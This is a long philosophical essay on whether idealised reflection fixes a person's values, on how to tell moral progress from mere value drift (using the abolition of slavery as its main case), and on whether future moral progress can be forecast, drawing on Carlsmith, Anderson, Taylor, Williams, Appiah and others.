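The greatest drawback is that she could never be wrong about the procedure, because if her preferences set the standard for everything else, there is no standard for judging those preferences. Yet people do seem to make such mistakes. Someone who found that her favourite method of reflection would lead her to abandon something she cherished could reasonably start to doubt the method. Other people might prefer a procedure that locked in their current beliefs and left them permanently deceived. The altruist who refuses to read the novel may be protecting her values or may just be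 closed-minded, and we cannot tell which from her present preferences.

Even if these people would choose differently when more idealised, we would still need to know which idealised version of them to ask, which was the original question. One way to stop the regress is to accept any procedure that a person would endorse after going through it.

Almost any procedure could meet this condition, or as Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Someone who has gone through a procedure judges it by the values it gave her, so she will naturally think well of it. The altruist will approve of her choice whether she reads the novel or avoids it. A competent brainwasher could also make his victims grateful.

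More checking helps less than one might hope, because any stopping point seems arbitrary. Suppose that what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies had spent a thousand years approving each step. Using a hundred copies, or a billion years, might have exposed a mistake that this process missed. Carlsmith compares adding further checks to a game of naming the largest number.

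The regress is a problem for someone who wants the procedure to define what is valuable, because she has to say exactly where it ends. He is not complaining that we lack the resources to run such a process. In practice, it can be sensible to trust a process that is merely better than one's present judgement, and small steps that each endorse the next may be easier to trust than one large step.

### Would idealised selves agree?

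The choice of procedure would matter much less if all the reasonable ones produced the same values. The altruist could then read the novel first, last or never without changing the result. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, though he gives no particular reason to expect it.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that we should not expect different people to agree. The kind of agreement it considers is WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand accurately what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. Conditions are reasonably good when nothing major, such as an irreversible early decision, would stop these people from achieving a very good future if they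 tried.

WAM-convergence requires people to be motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she is attached to helping the poor rather than to doing what is best.

There are some reasons for optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. Such disagreements should shrink as people learn more and reason better, and Forethought expects advanced AI to help with both. People might also become more willing to act on their conclusions as they grow richer, because they would run out of selfish uses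 for money before they ran out of good causes.

Forethought gives these points limited weight. It notes that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion. People can agree on health and wealth now while disagreeing about what they are for, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying preferences will both want to cure diseases. But if technology let each of them perfect a human life, the first might produce undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

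The essay also compares reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. This comparison assumes the walkers have no common destination. If they were both heading for the same town, walking further would bring them together.

Forethought's main argument concerns whether anything could draw them together. If moral realism is true, there is a moral truth for everyone to find. But because this truth does not depend on what people want, it would probably strike most of them as weird or even alien. They might then learn it and not act on it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people to act, they might avoid learning this truth at all.

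If subjectivism is true, what a person should value stays closer to what she already cares about, but nothing ensures that different people will converge on the same values. A single correct procedure for everyone might ensure it, though a subjectivist who dislikes that procedure has no evident reason to follow it. If people use their own procedures, they have to make many choices that consistency and factual knowledge do not settle. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want to maximise pleasure, would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best (including ones nobody has had yet) and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences for such agreement to expecting two people to pick "the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

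Realists could reply that goodness may be a property of some experiences, and that people who have those experiences become more likely to recognise it. Different minds could then converge just by having them. Forethought sees some merit in this view but thinks that nobody should be confident of it, and adds that the best experiences might be open only to beings very unlike us. Realists could also object that if our present moral judgements are any guide to the truth, it is unlikely to be wholly alien, and that without some trust in those judgements it is hard to see how moral inquiry could begin.

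The argument is more convincing against exact agreement than against rough agreement. Forethought needs exact agreement because it believes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small differences in values could lose much of that value. But for the man deciding whether to give raga another year, it would be enough if most of his plausible idealised selves were glad he had persisted.

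Rough agreement among idealised selves could also rule out some choices. As Carlsmith says, probably few of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, and none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. Doing these things would therefore be a mistake for him, even if his idealised selves disagreed about nearly everything else. Similarly, people who cannot agree on a voting method may all reject one that would make everyone lose horribly.

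The word "plausible" matters here because, as we have seen, the right brain surgery could produce an enthusiastic brick-eater. To exclude that self, Carlsmith has to judge which changes count as idealisation. That judgement is easy to accept, but the same method helps the altruist less with the novel, because her egoist self is a much more plausible candidate.

People who agree only in part may still be able to bargain. Forethought imagines people who care only about bliss and others who care mainly about wisdom creating a shared society whose members are both blissful and wise. But similar values do not always make bargaining easier. Two groups that both prize worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mostly about the environment. Threats could also undo the benefits of bargaining, if one side extorted concessions by promising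 to do things the other found terrible.

### Values that people create

If no procedure has special authority and the idealised selves do not all agree, an idealised self cannot make every choice for a person. Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a person's values, and that people will have to make them throughout their reflection, not just at the end.

He supports this with a simple version of subjectivism, according to which you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. If you already have full information and ask yourself what to do, this becomes circular. You should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation, which is what you are trying to decide. No further fact about what you would choose can settle the question, so you can settle it only by choosing.

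Carlsmith allows that some people may already have a determinate self, as a seed may already determine a tree, and that they can fail by its standards. But he thinks they are still free to reject it. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks that even if it did, the friend would not have to accept its values. He would have learned only what he would become under certain conditions, and would still have to decide how to respond.

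The altruist is in the same position. She knows exactly what the novel would do to her, but this does not settle whether she should read it. She can consult the self who has read it and the self who has not, but she has to decide how much each opinion counts. Carlsmith says this makes subjectivism more like existentialism than many subjectivists admit.

A realist will reply that people can get such choices wrong. If they cannot, the choices look arbitrary, like that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay with no reason to prefer either. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, but he expects that we can at least distinguish these choices from the ass's, because a choice that creates values does not leave the chooser indifferent.

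This does not fully answer the objection. The altruist might care passionately about her decision and still have nothing to say in its favour except that she made it. She also does not seem to experience it as an act of creation. She hesitates because she is afraid of making a mistake, and a realist can accept that this is what she fears, since on the realist view there is something for her to be mistaken about. But even if the realist is right, she cannot tell in advance whether reading the novel would bring her closer to the truth or further from it, and afterwards she would feel sure that it had brought her closer.

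## Telling moral progress from mere change

Once the altruist has read the novel, her confidence that it improved her is very weak evidence that it did. Societies are in a similar position. Most people in Britain think their country improved morally when it abolished slavery, gave women the vote and stopped prosecuting gay men, but they judge these changes by values that the changes helped to form. To learn anything from moral progress, they have to be able to tell it from value drift, a change in values that doesn't reflect any improvement.

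### How drift looks from the present

A simple model shows how easy it is to confuse moral progress with mere change. It comes from an online forum discussion about whether to defer to the morals of future societies, where one participant posted a graph of random walks. Suppose n numbers describe a society's values, each recording how much weight the society gives to something such as loyalty, mercy or personal freedom. Every century, each number changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance s², independently of the other numbers and of earlier changes. Variances of independent changes add up, so the expected squared change in each number over t centuries is s²t. By Pythagoras's theorem, the expected squared distance between the society's starting and final values is n·s²·t.

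If n is 10 and s is 1, the typical distance from today's values is about 5.5 three centuries ago, 4.5 two centuries ago and 3.2 one century ago. The values changed at random, but anyone who measures the past by today's values will see a steady approach to the present. In about 85% of individual histories, the values of three centuries ago are further from today's than those of two centuries ago. With a hundred numbers instead of ten, this is true of nearly all histories.

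The same rule makes the future look like decline, because values will typically be 3.2 away from ours in a century and 4.5 away in two. People living then will see our values as a step towards their own. A landowner in 1500 could have drawn the same graph ending at his own values.

The forum participant argued that we should expect the past to look worse the further back we go whether morals drift at random or progress, so the fact that it does look worse doesn't favour either explanation. They did not claim that morals really change at random.

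In principle, measuring how far past values are from ours could rule out pure drift. If values had moved in a constant direction at a constant speed, the values of three centuries ago would be three times as far from ours as those of one century ago. Under a random walk, they would be only about 1.7 times as far. But values could also move steadily in a bad direction. The same participant suggests that as societies grow richer, people may increasingly adopt ideas because they sound good rather than because they help anyone live well. That would produce a consistent trend, and the people whose values had changed with it would approve of it.

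### Being glad afterwards

A natural response is to ask people who have lived on both sides of a change. John Newton was a deeply religious slave trader who had no moral scruples about his trade. He came to look back on it in horror only later in life, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton knew both points of view, so his verdict seems to deserve special weight. But the altruist will also know both points of view once she has read the novel.

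Elizabeth Harman examines this kind of evidence in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). People often reason from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it", and often they are right to, as when someone makes himself go to the gym. But the inference fails in Derek Parfit's famous case of a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to have a baby now. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait. She should still wait, because she could give a child a much better start in life when she is older. Harman does not think the mother's later gladness is irrational. People can reasonably prefer the life they actually have, and the people in it, to an alternative that would have been better, so their preference doesn't show that they chose well.

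In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace traces this gladness to attachment. The mother's love for her child commits her to being glad that the child exists, and so to affirming the decision that the child's existence depended on, even if she still sees that it was a mistake. She formed the attachment only after the decision, so it could not have justified the decision when she made it. Wallace thinks the problem extends well beyond private life, because many people love work or a culture that could not have existed in its present form without serious injustice. A scholar may be unable to wholeheartedly regret the sugar fortune used to found her college.

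Societies form such attachments too. If slavery had survived, many people might now be attached to ways of life that depended on it, and might be glad that the abolitionists had failed. Later approval is therefore better evidence of moral progress when attachment doesn't explain it. Attachment is unlikely to explain Newton's horror, because he was condemning much of his own life. But he came to feel it when a growing movement was challenging the slave trade, so he may have been responding to what others thought of him.

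### Judging the transition

In *Sources of the Self* (1989) and the essay *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor proposes looking at how people got from one view to the other. He describes practical reasoning as reasoning about transitions. He counts a move from view A to view B as a gain if people make it by resolving a contradiction in A, clearing up a confusion that A relied on, or acknowledging something important that A had screened out.

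Taylor gives the example of Joe, who is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he sees that love and resentment are compatible, his doubt disappears. We usually call a change of view an improvement because we have compared the two views and found the later one better. In Joe's case we can reason in the opposite direction and trust his later view because we can see which mistake he corrected to reach it.

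Joe's change of mind has a direction, which the random-walk model leaves out. A random walk looks the same run forwards or backwards, but Joe could return to his old doubt only by forgetting the distinction he had drawn.

Taylor's test only compares an earlier view with a later one, so it does not show that the later view is right. When Cindy gave up average utilitarianism, she resolved a conflict between her principle and one of her judgements, but her new principle may conflict with her other judgements.

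Alasdair MacIntyre makes a further demand in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977). People who discover that they have badly misread their own situation need a new account that explains both how they could sensibly have believed the old one and how it misled them. For example, a man who believed he was a valued employee until his firm sacked him now doubts his whole understanding of the past few years, and he needs such an account to recover. MacIntyre thinks that major advances in science meet the same demand. Galileo's work, for instance, made sense of the difficulties that earlier astronomers had run into.

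The need to explain past error is especially pressing in ethics. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* points out that it is hard to explain why so many people in the past were completely ignorant of moral truths that seem nearly self-evident to us. If we cannot explain why they were wrong, we have less reason to be confident that they were mistaken and we are not.

### The abolition of slavery

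Elizabeth Anderson has applied similar ideas to the abolition of slavery. In her lecture *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she asks how we can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without assuming that what we already believe is right. Central to her answer is contention, by which she means the many ways people challenge the principles that govern how they treat one another, including argument, lawsuits, protest and revolution.

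Britain's campaign involved most of these. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems, sermons and images about the slave trade spread within a few years, while antislavery groups all over the country petitioned Parliament and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then halted the movement. It revived because activists in Britain persisted and enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

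Anderson thinks that the resistance of enslaved people was evidence about the morality of slavery. In the interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), she recalls that slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that their slaves were content and better off than free workers in the North. But slaves steadily escaped to the North, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. In Taylor's terms, the slaveholders' view screened out what the slaves made of their situation.

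Anderson's step from "enslaved people rejected slavery" to "slavery was wrong" depends on her general view of ethics. She holds that moral principles are those that everyone could will together, so a large group's refusal to live under a rule counts directly against it. Someone with a different theory could accept all her facts about escapes and still ask what made them morally decisive. But even without her theory, those facts refute the slaveholders' own defence that slavery was good for the slaves.

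Contradictions are easy to find as well, even among slavery's opponents. The French philosopher Condorcet argued that women should have equal rights immediately, because denying them violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the slaves' rights, but he proposed freeing them over several decades to avoid ruining their owners and the economy. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, and uses it to show that careful thought does little to protect people from bias when they think alone.

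She can also explain, as MacIntyre asks, how slaveholders came to be so wrong. Powerful people make the rules and rarely have to answer to those who suffer under them. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, add that oppression produces misleading evidence in its own favour. If a society keeps a group out of school and confines it to menial work, its members have little chance to show their abilities, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they have none.

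Extreme inequality can also suppress sympathy in people who otherwise have plenty of it. Buchanan and Powell retell Tocqueville's story of an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France who wrote an affectionate letter to her daughter. Halfway through, she mentions that the authorities are punishing neighbours of hers for a tax protest. They have broken the leader on the wheel and are hanging his followers, which she calls a fine example to others.

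Emancipation then tested each side's predictions. In another lecture, *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the systems of free labour that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery as experiments in living, which can show whether people can live by a moral principle. Whether these experiments seemed successful depended partly on who was judging. Jamaica's sugar output fell after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to work their own plots. A planter could call this change a failure, while a freed farmer could call it the purpose of freedom. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them, and that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped how others understood freedom.

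She does not claim that any of this is proof. In the interview, she compares techniques for correcting bias to blind trials in medicine, whose results deserve more confidence than those of other trials but can still be wrong. But her evidence does avoid the circularity she was worried about, because the slaves' escapes counted against the slaveholders' claims at the time, and would have done so whatever people later came to value.

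### Insight and manipulation

Abolitionists also used poems and pictures to work on people's feelings, and the altruist's novel might do much the same. Joe Carlsmith suggests telling insight from manipulation by asking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A hypnotist who can make his subject believe that Paris is in France could just as easily make him believe that it is in Peru, so the subject has learned nothing about Paris. A good proof, by contrast, could not have persuaded people of the opposite conclusion.

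The test gives the right answer in these cases but the wrong one in others. A child who trusts her teacher completely would have believed anything he told her about fractions, yet he is teaching her, not manipulating her. We could reply that the teacher would not have said it if it were false, so her belief depends on the truth through him. This reply works well for mathematics but is harder to use for values, because whether the teacher has any truth to pass on may be the point in dispute.

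Manipulation can also depend on content. Planters readily accepted arguments that their slaves were happy, and would have rejected equally skilful arguments that their slaves were miserable. The arguments they accepted were persuasive because the content flattered people who profited from slavery. The altruist's novel may be similar. Even if it succeeds only because egoism in particular appeals to something in her, that doesn't settle whether she should welcome the appeal.

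It may help to ask what the persuasion draws attention to and whether its effect survives when people understand how it works. A reader who learned that an abolitionist had chosen a picture of a slave ship to shock her could still check how many people the ship carried and in what conditions. If the picture was accurate, her shock was a response to something real. The altruist cannot make a comparable check, because the novel contains no falsehoods and she already knows the relevant facts.

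### Explanations written by the winners

Any victorious movement might be able to explain its opponents' errors. If the defenders of slavery had won, they might now teach that sentimental pamphlets misled people who had never seen a plantation. They did offer explanations of this kind. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves ran away because they had a disease, which he named drapetomania.

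Cartwright's proposal shows that a determined theorist can explain almost anything, but it also shows how to compare explanations. He had to invent a disease whose only evidence was the behaviour he wanted to explain. The rival explanation, that people ran away because they hated being slaves, was what the runaways themselves said, and it also accounted for the broken tools and stolen pigs that Anderson mentions. Such a comparison depends on the records that the losing side was able to leave. If slavery had won, there might have been just as much evidence against it, but historians would have had less interest in preserving that evidence.

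A related worry is that abolition might easily never have happened. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that there was no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere until the British one of the eighteenth century. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent campaigns. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the timing of the British campaign, in the late 1780s, with the American Revolution and its aftermath.

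People can make discoveries by luck, so this doesn't show that abolition was drift. Fleming might never have noticed the mould that produced penicillin, but it would have killed bacteria anyway. Contingency is still a reason not to rely on history to improve by itself. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer defends a cautious version of the idea that history does improve by itself. He argues that social change is biased towards improvement because societies store moral gains in their institutions and pass them on. He doesn't expect a final state of perfection or assume moral facts independent of human minds. His view allows for long delays and reversals, so a single late campaign against slavery doesn't refute it, though the trend would have been little comfort to people who lived through the delay.

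A more direct challenge comes from *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024), which examines the popular theory that moral progress often happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether this is true.

They concentrate on the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think that people revise their moral beliefs when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently. As evidence, Kumar and Campbell cite experiments on trolley problems, in which someone can save five people at the cost of one. In one experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who had first considered killing one person by direct physical contact rated a case in which the death was a side effect differently from people who saw the cases in another order. The average difference was only half a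 point on a seven-point scale, which is small compared with a change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust. Psychologists also have other explanations for the effect, and judgements about trolleys may reveal little about judgements of equality.

Small changes might accumulate if people reasoned about an issue often and each change lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that has followed the same people over time to find out.

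In historical cases, it is also hard to show that knowledge changed people's moral beliefs. Suppose that accurate knowledge of the plantations and opposition to slavery spread through Britain in the same decades. To conclude that the knowledge led people to oppose slavery, we would need evidence that the same individuals acquired both, that the knowledge came first, and that nothing else caused both. The people who read pamphlets about the plantations may already have opposed slavery. Social pressure may also have led people to repeat the facts and the moral conclusion together. Rehren and Blunden think the data needed to settle such questions do not exist for any historical case they know of.

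Their criticism applies only to the claim that reasoning changed many people's beliefs directly. They set aside the possibility that a few people reasoned well and the rest followed because of prestige, law or conformity. Most of us believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because somebody told us so, which doesn't count against astronomy. Similarly, abolition could have corrected an error even if most of its supporters were only copying their neighbours.

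Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against a practice, this is very strong evidence that we cannot all will it together. This part of her case is weaker if many of them signed petitions because everyone in their chapter was signing. The resistance of enslaved people is stronger evidence, because they knew slavery at first hand and often risked their lives by resisting.

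People can also correct a mistake without much reasoning. Rehren and Blunden report that contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, while knowledge of the other group matters less. This counts against Kumar and Campbell, but not necessarily against Taylor, because a man who begins to sympathise with his neighbours may notice suffering he had screened out. *The dynamics of moral progress* goes further and argues that the main cause of moral progress is change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people make moral judgements. On this view, we should ask whether new conditions put people in a better position to judge, as well as whether anybody argued well.

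### Measures of progress

A single measure of moral progress would make it easier to tell progress from mere change, because we could apply it to any two societies without investigating how one turned into the other. The most popular candidate is the expanding circle, the idea that people make moral progress by extending their concern to more beings. But if we choose a measure because it suits our present values, drift towards those values will count as progress. We would need some reason to trust the measure other than our own high score on it.

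The expanding circle also conflates which beings count at all with how much their interests count. Rafael Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls these the circle's width and depth. He pictures Peter Singer's view, which gives equal weight to comparable interests whoever has them, as a cylinder. The view that foreigners and animals matter, but matter less, is a cone that may be just as wide. Women in past societies were rarely outside the circle entirely, so much of the progress in their treatment consisted of giving their interests more weight.

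Some moral progress shrinks the circle of moral concern. It may be an improvement when people stop sacrificing the living to the supposed wishes of their ancestors, or stop protecting sacred objects that have no interests. Other progress concerns actions rather than beings, as when societies stopped condemning interracial relationships and began condemning sexual harassment. Defenders of the expanding circle could stretch the phrase to cover these cases, but Ruiz objects that it would then be just another name for moral progress and explain nothing.

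Measuring progress by closeness to an ideal society leads to a dilemma that Buchanan and Powell take from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles our own society, we can judge it fairly well, but it probably reflects our blind spots. If it is very different, we know too little about how people would live in it to be sure that it is ideal. Making the ideal more abstract doesn't help, because people would have to fill in the details before using it, which leads to the same dilemma.

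Gaus therefore recommends small improvements, which we can judge more reliably. Buchanan and Powell accept that this approach may leave the worst injustices untouched, since a society may not recognise them as injustices. They think the risk is usually worth taking if disadvantaged people can make themselves heard and society tolerates bold experiments in living.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explores another approach, on which a change can count as progress solely because the right procedure produced it. Taylor treats a good transition as evidence that the new view is better, whereas on this approach the transition makes the new view better. One example in the paper comes from Philip Kitcher, who describes an ideal conversation in which everyone affected takes part, knows the relevant facts, sympathises with the others and regards them as equals. He counts a change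 as progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

Kitcher recognises that the conversation may never begin. If women have learned to accept that certain ambitions are not for them, they will not complain, and well-meaning men may conclude that nothing is wrong. He therefore wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even when nobody objects. Anderson's emphasis on contention has the same weakness, and it is worse for animals and future generations, who cannot protest. The procedural approach also requires us to work out the right procedure from past cases of progress, so it depends on our having identified those cases correctly.

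Buchanan and Powell prefer an account that is pluralistic and provisional. It recognises several kinds of progress, including better compliance with valid moral norms and better motives, and treats every item on its list as open to revision. It excludes lucky improvements to which people's moral capacities contributed nothing. The account could become more demanding if societies found ever more ways to improve without serious moral costs, because people might eventually refuse to call a costly improvement progress at all. Buchanan and Powell illustrate such costs by contrasting the American Civil War with abolition in the British Empire, which they say involved no bloodshed. That is too kind to Britain, since colonial forces killed hundreds of people when they put down the Jamaican slave revolt of 1831.

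The obvious complaint is that such a list explains very little. Buchanan and Powell reply that morality may have no single basis, but that judgements of progress are still more reliable when people have good information, hear from those whom earlier discussions excluded, know how norms have changed before, and can argue as equals. A society may need to overcome some injustice before it meets these conditions. This is plausible, but it gives every society a flattering reason to think that it has now improved enough to judge progress.

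A long list also makes it easy to find some respect in which almost any change was progress. Ruiz includes both expanding and contracting the moral circle, and both starting and ceasing to treat an action as a moral matter, so we cannot use the list alone to decide which changes were improvements. We still have to ask what mistake people corrected in each case. We can answer in detail for the abolition of slavery, but it is much harder to answer for the decline of the extended family in rich countries, where many people now hardly know their second cousins. Their ancestors might have found this shocking, and it isn't obvious what those ancestors had misunderstood.

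## Anticipating moral progress without specifying it

People can usually identify the moral mistakes they have corrected more easily than the ones they will correct next. A Londoner in 1700 might well have expected his descendants to find fault with his morals, and he would have been right. But if he could have said exactly what they would object to and why, he would already have made much of the progress himself. Anyone forecasting moral progress therefore has to leave part of the forecast unspecified, and it is hard to leave out enough without making the forecast useless.

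### The invention of the wheel

Karl Popper stated the general problem in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to have found laws from which people could predict the course of history. A blog essay, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his argument, whose main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
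2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines two people in the Old Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since a full prediction would have to include the concept itself.

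Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. He hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions, and Popper hasn't shown by logic alone that people will ever know things we don't. The objection is correct, but the article accepts that they very probably will, because the past is full of discoveries that nobody expected, and this likelihood is enough to create a real problem for forecasters.

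A more important limit is that having an idea differs from knowing that it is true and from persuading other people to accept it. For more than three centuries, mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem and expect a proof without having one. Similarly, nobody in 1700 needed to invent the idea that slavery was wrong, because a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed a protest against it in 1688. A forecaster who predicted that most people would eventually agree with them would have been predicting the spread of an old idea, which the story of the wheel does not rule out.

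Other moral changes did need a new concept. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker recounts how a group of American women in the 1970s found that they had all put up with similar treatment from men at work and had no name for it. They settled on "sexual harassment". Anyone in 1950 who had described this treatment as a single kind of wrong would already have had the concept. But an observer without the concept could have noticed that many women worked for men who could sack them, and that these women had nobody to complain to. She could then have predicted that people would come to see something wrong in how some of these men behaved.

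She would have forecast that a change was coming, roughly where, and under what conditions. Forecasts like this are common in technology. As Mises Wire mentions, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Popper also accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions, as long as the outcome did not depend on new knowledge.

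### Probably guilty of something

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it, but he does not say which. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. The harm has to be closer to death or slavery than to an insult, and he has in mind something comparable to a million victims a year.

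His first argument is inductive. Nearly every other society we know of oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, launched unnecessary wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Perhaps some generation will eventually get everything right, but Williams expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

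This argument works only if past societies were mistaken, not just different from us, since random drift in values would also make the past look bad. Karnofsky reports a related objection in *"Moral Progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. When he proposed trying to make decisions that will look good in hindsight, readers often asked why they should care what future people think, since those people will simply have different views. Williams addresses his argument to moral realists and assumes that people can do wrong without knowing it. Someone who ties values to ideal reflection could also accept a version of the argument, provided that slaveholders would have rejected slavery after such reflection.

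The second argument is probabilistic and does not depend on history. Suppose there are 20 independent ways in which our practices might be catastrophically wrong, and we give each a probability of only 5%. The chance that we have avoided all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that we are guilty of at least one. Williams uses 15 possibilities in his example, which gives a 46% chance that we have avoided them all.

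We may be wrong about many moral questions, including who matters morally, what harms them, and how much we owe to strangers and future generations. On many of these questions, we could be wrong in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If they have no moral importance, American culture pressures many women who become pregnant by accident every year to accept life-changing burdens for no good reason.

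Williams thinks the calculation understates the danger, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, which makes it more likely that we have made at least one. But moral judgements can also go wrong together, which makes this less likely. Suppose there is a three in four chance that our moral judgement is generally good, in which case each of the 20 practices has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and a one in four chance that it is generally poor, in which case each has a 17% chance. The average for each practice is still 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 64% to about 38%. This is still alarming, especially since a society with poor judgement would have, on average, three or four catastrophes at once.

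To show that we might be wrong about something nobody has considered, Williams suggests that each human brain may contain a second consciousness that takes orders from the dominant one. The United States would then contain 300 million people whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve. Williams builds this example from a paper that Thomas Nagel published in 1971, so the idea was not entirely new. No example could be something nobody has considered, because Williams would have to think of it to write it down.

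### Arguments already in circulation

A forecaster who wants to say more can ask which existing arguments are likely to win. In a 2010 newspaper essay, *What will future generations condemn us for?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that people will come to condemn a practice. People have already heard the case against it. Its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than defend it morally. And the people who benefit from it avoid finding out what it involves. Slavery showed all three signs. Critics had long attacked it, planters asked how anyone could grow cotton without it, and people who ate slave-grown sugar preferred not to think about where the sugar came from.

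Appiah's candidates for future condemnation were the American prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly in institutions, and damage to the environment. Most of his readers had probably already worried about at least one of these. The first sign makes this almost inevitable, because it selects practices that people already criticise. Using it, someone in 1700 would have identified slavery, but someone in 1950 would have missed sexual harassment.

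The signs can also mislead. Medieval Christians had heard many arguments against lending money at interest, and lenders could reply that trade would collapse without credit. Savers today rarely ask what their bank does with their deposits. Yet most people in rich countries now see nothing wrong with moderate interest. A forecaster who relied on the signs would have expected the critics of interest to win, so the signs are more useful for choosing which practices to examine than for predicting what we will conclude.

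In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and colleagues tried to predict changes in opinion more precisely. They started from the observation that American liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, whereas conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness therefore have the widest audience. The researchers asked people which kinds of argument supported each side of various moral issues, and worked out which side harm and fairness arguments supported more. Their model predicted that this side would gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and would gain it faster the larger its advantage. These predictions closely matched 44 years of American polling.

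To see how such an advantage could change public opinion, suppose that each year 3% of a position's opponents hear an argument that converts them, while 1% of its supporters convert the other way. Support will rise until the two flows are equal, at 75%. If it starts at 20%, it will reach about 66% after 44 years. This doesn't require anyone to become wiser, and the position could be a bad one that has many persuasive arguments.

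The model therefore predicts popularity, and we need some further reason to count a popular change as moral progress. Strimling explains the success of harm and fairness arguments by their appeal to both political camps, not by their importance in most moral theories. The polls also cover only issues that somebody had thought to ask about, so a moral question that occurred to nobody before 2010 has no 44-year record to compare with the model.

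### Maps of possible values

The philosopher John Danaher takes a broader approach in *Axiological Futurism*, proposing that researchers systematically study how human values might change. An axiology, in his sense, specifies what is good or bad, who counts morally, which goods and beings matter most, and what attitude people should take to them. It can change when people add or remove a good, widen or narrow the circle of those who count, or rank things differently. He calls the full set of possible axiologies "axiological possibility space". The futurist's job is to map this space and work out which routes societies might take through it.

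Danaher does not expect precise predictions, and he accepts that Popper's objections apply. People also react to forecasts, so a vivid description of a society without privacy might help create that society or provoke people into preventing it. He compares the work to scenario planning, in which an organisation prepares for several futures without assuming that any one of them will happen.

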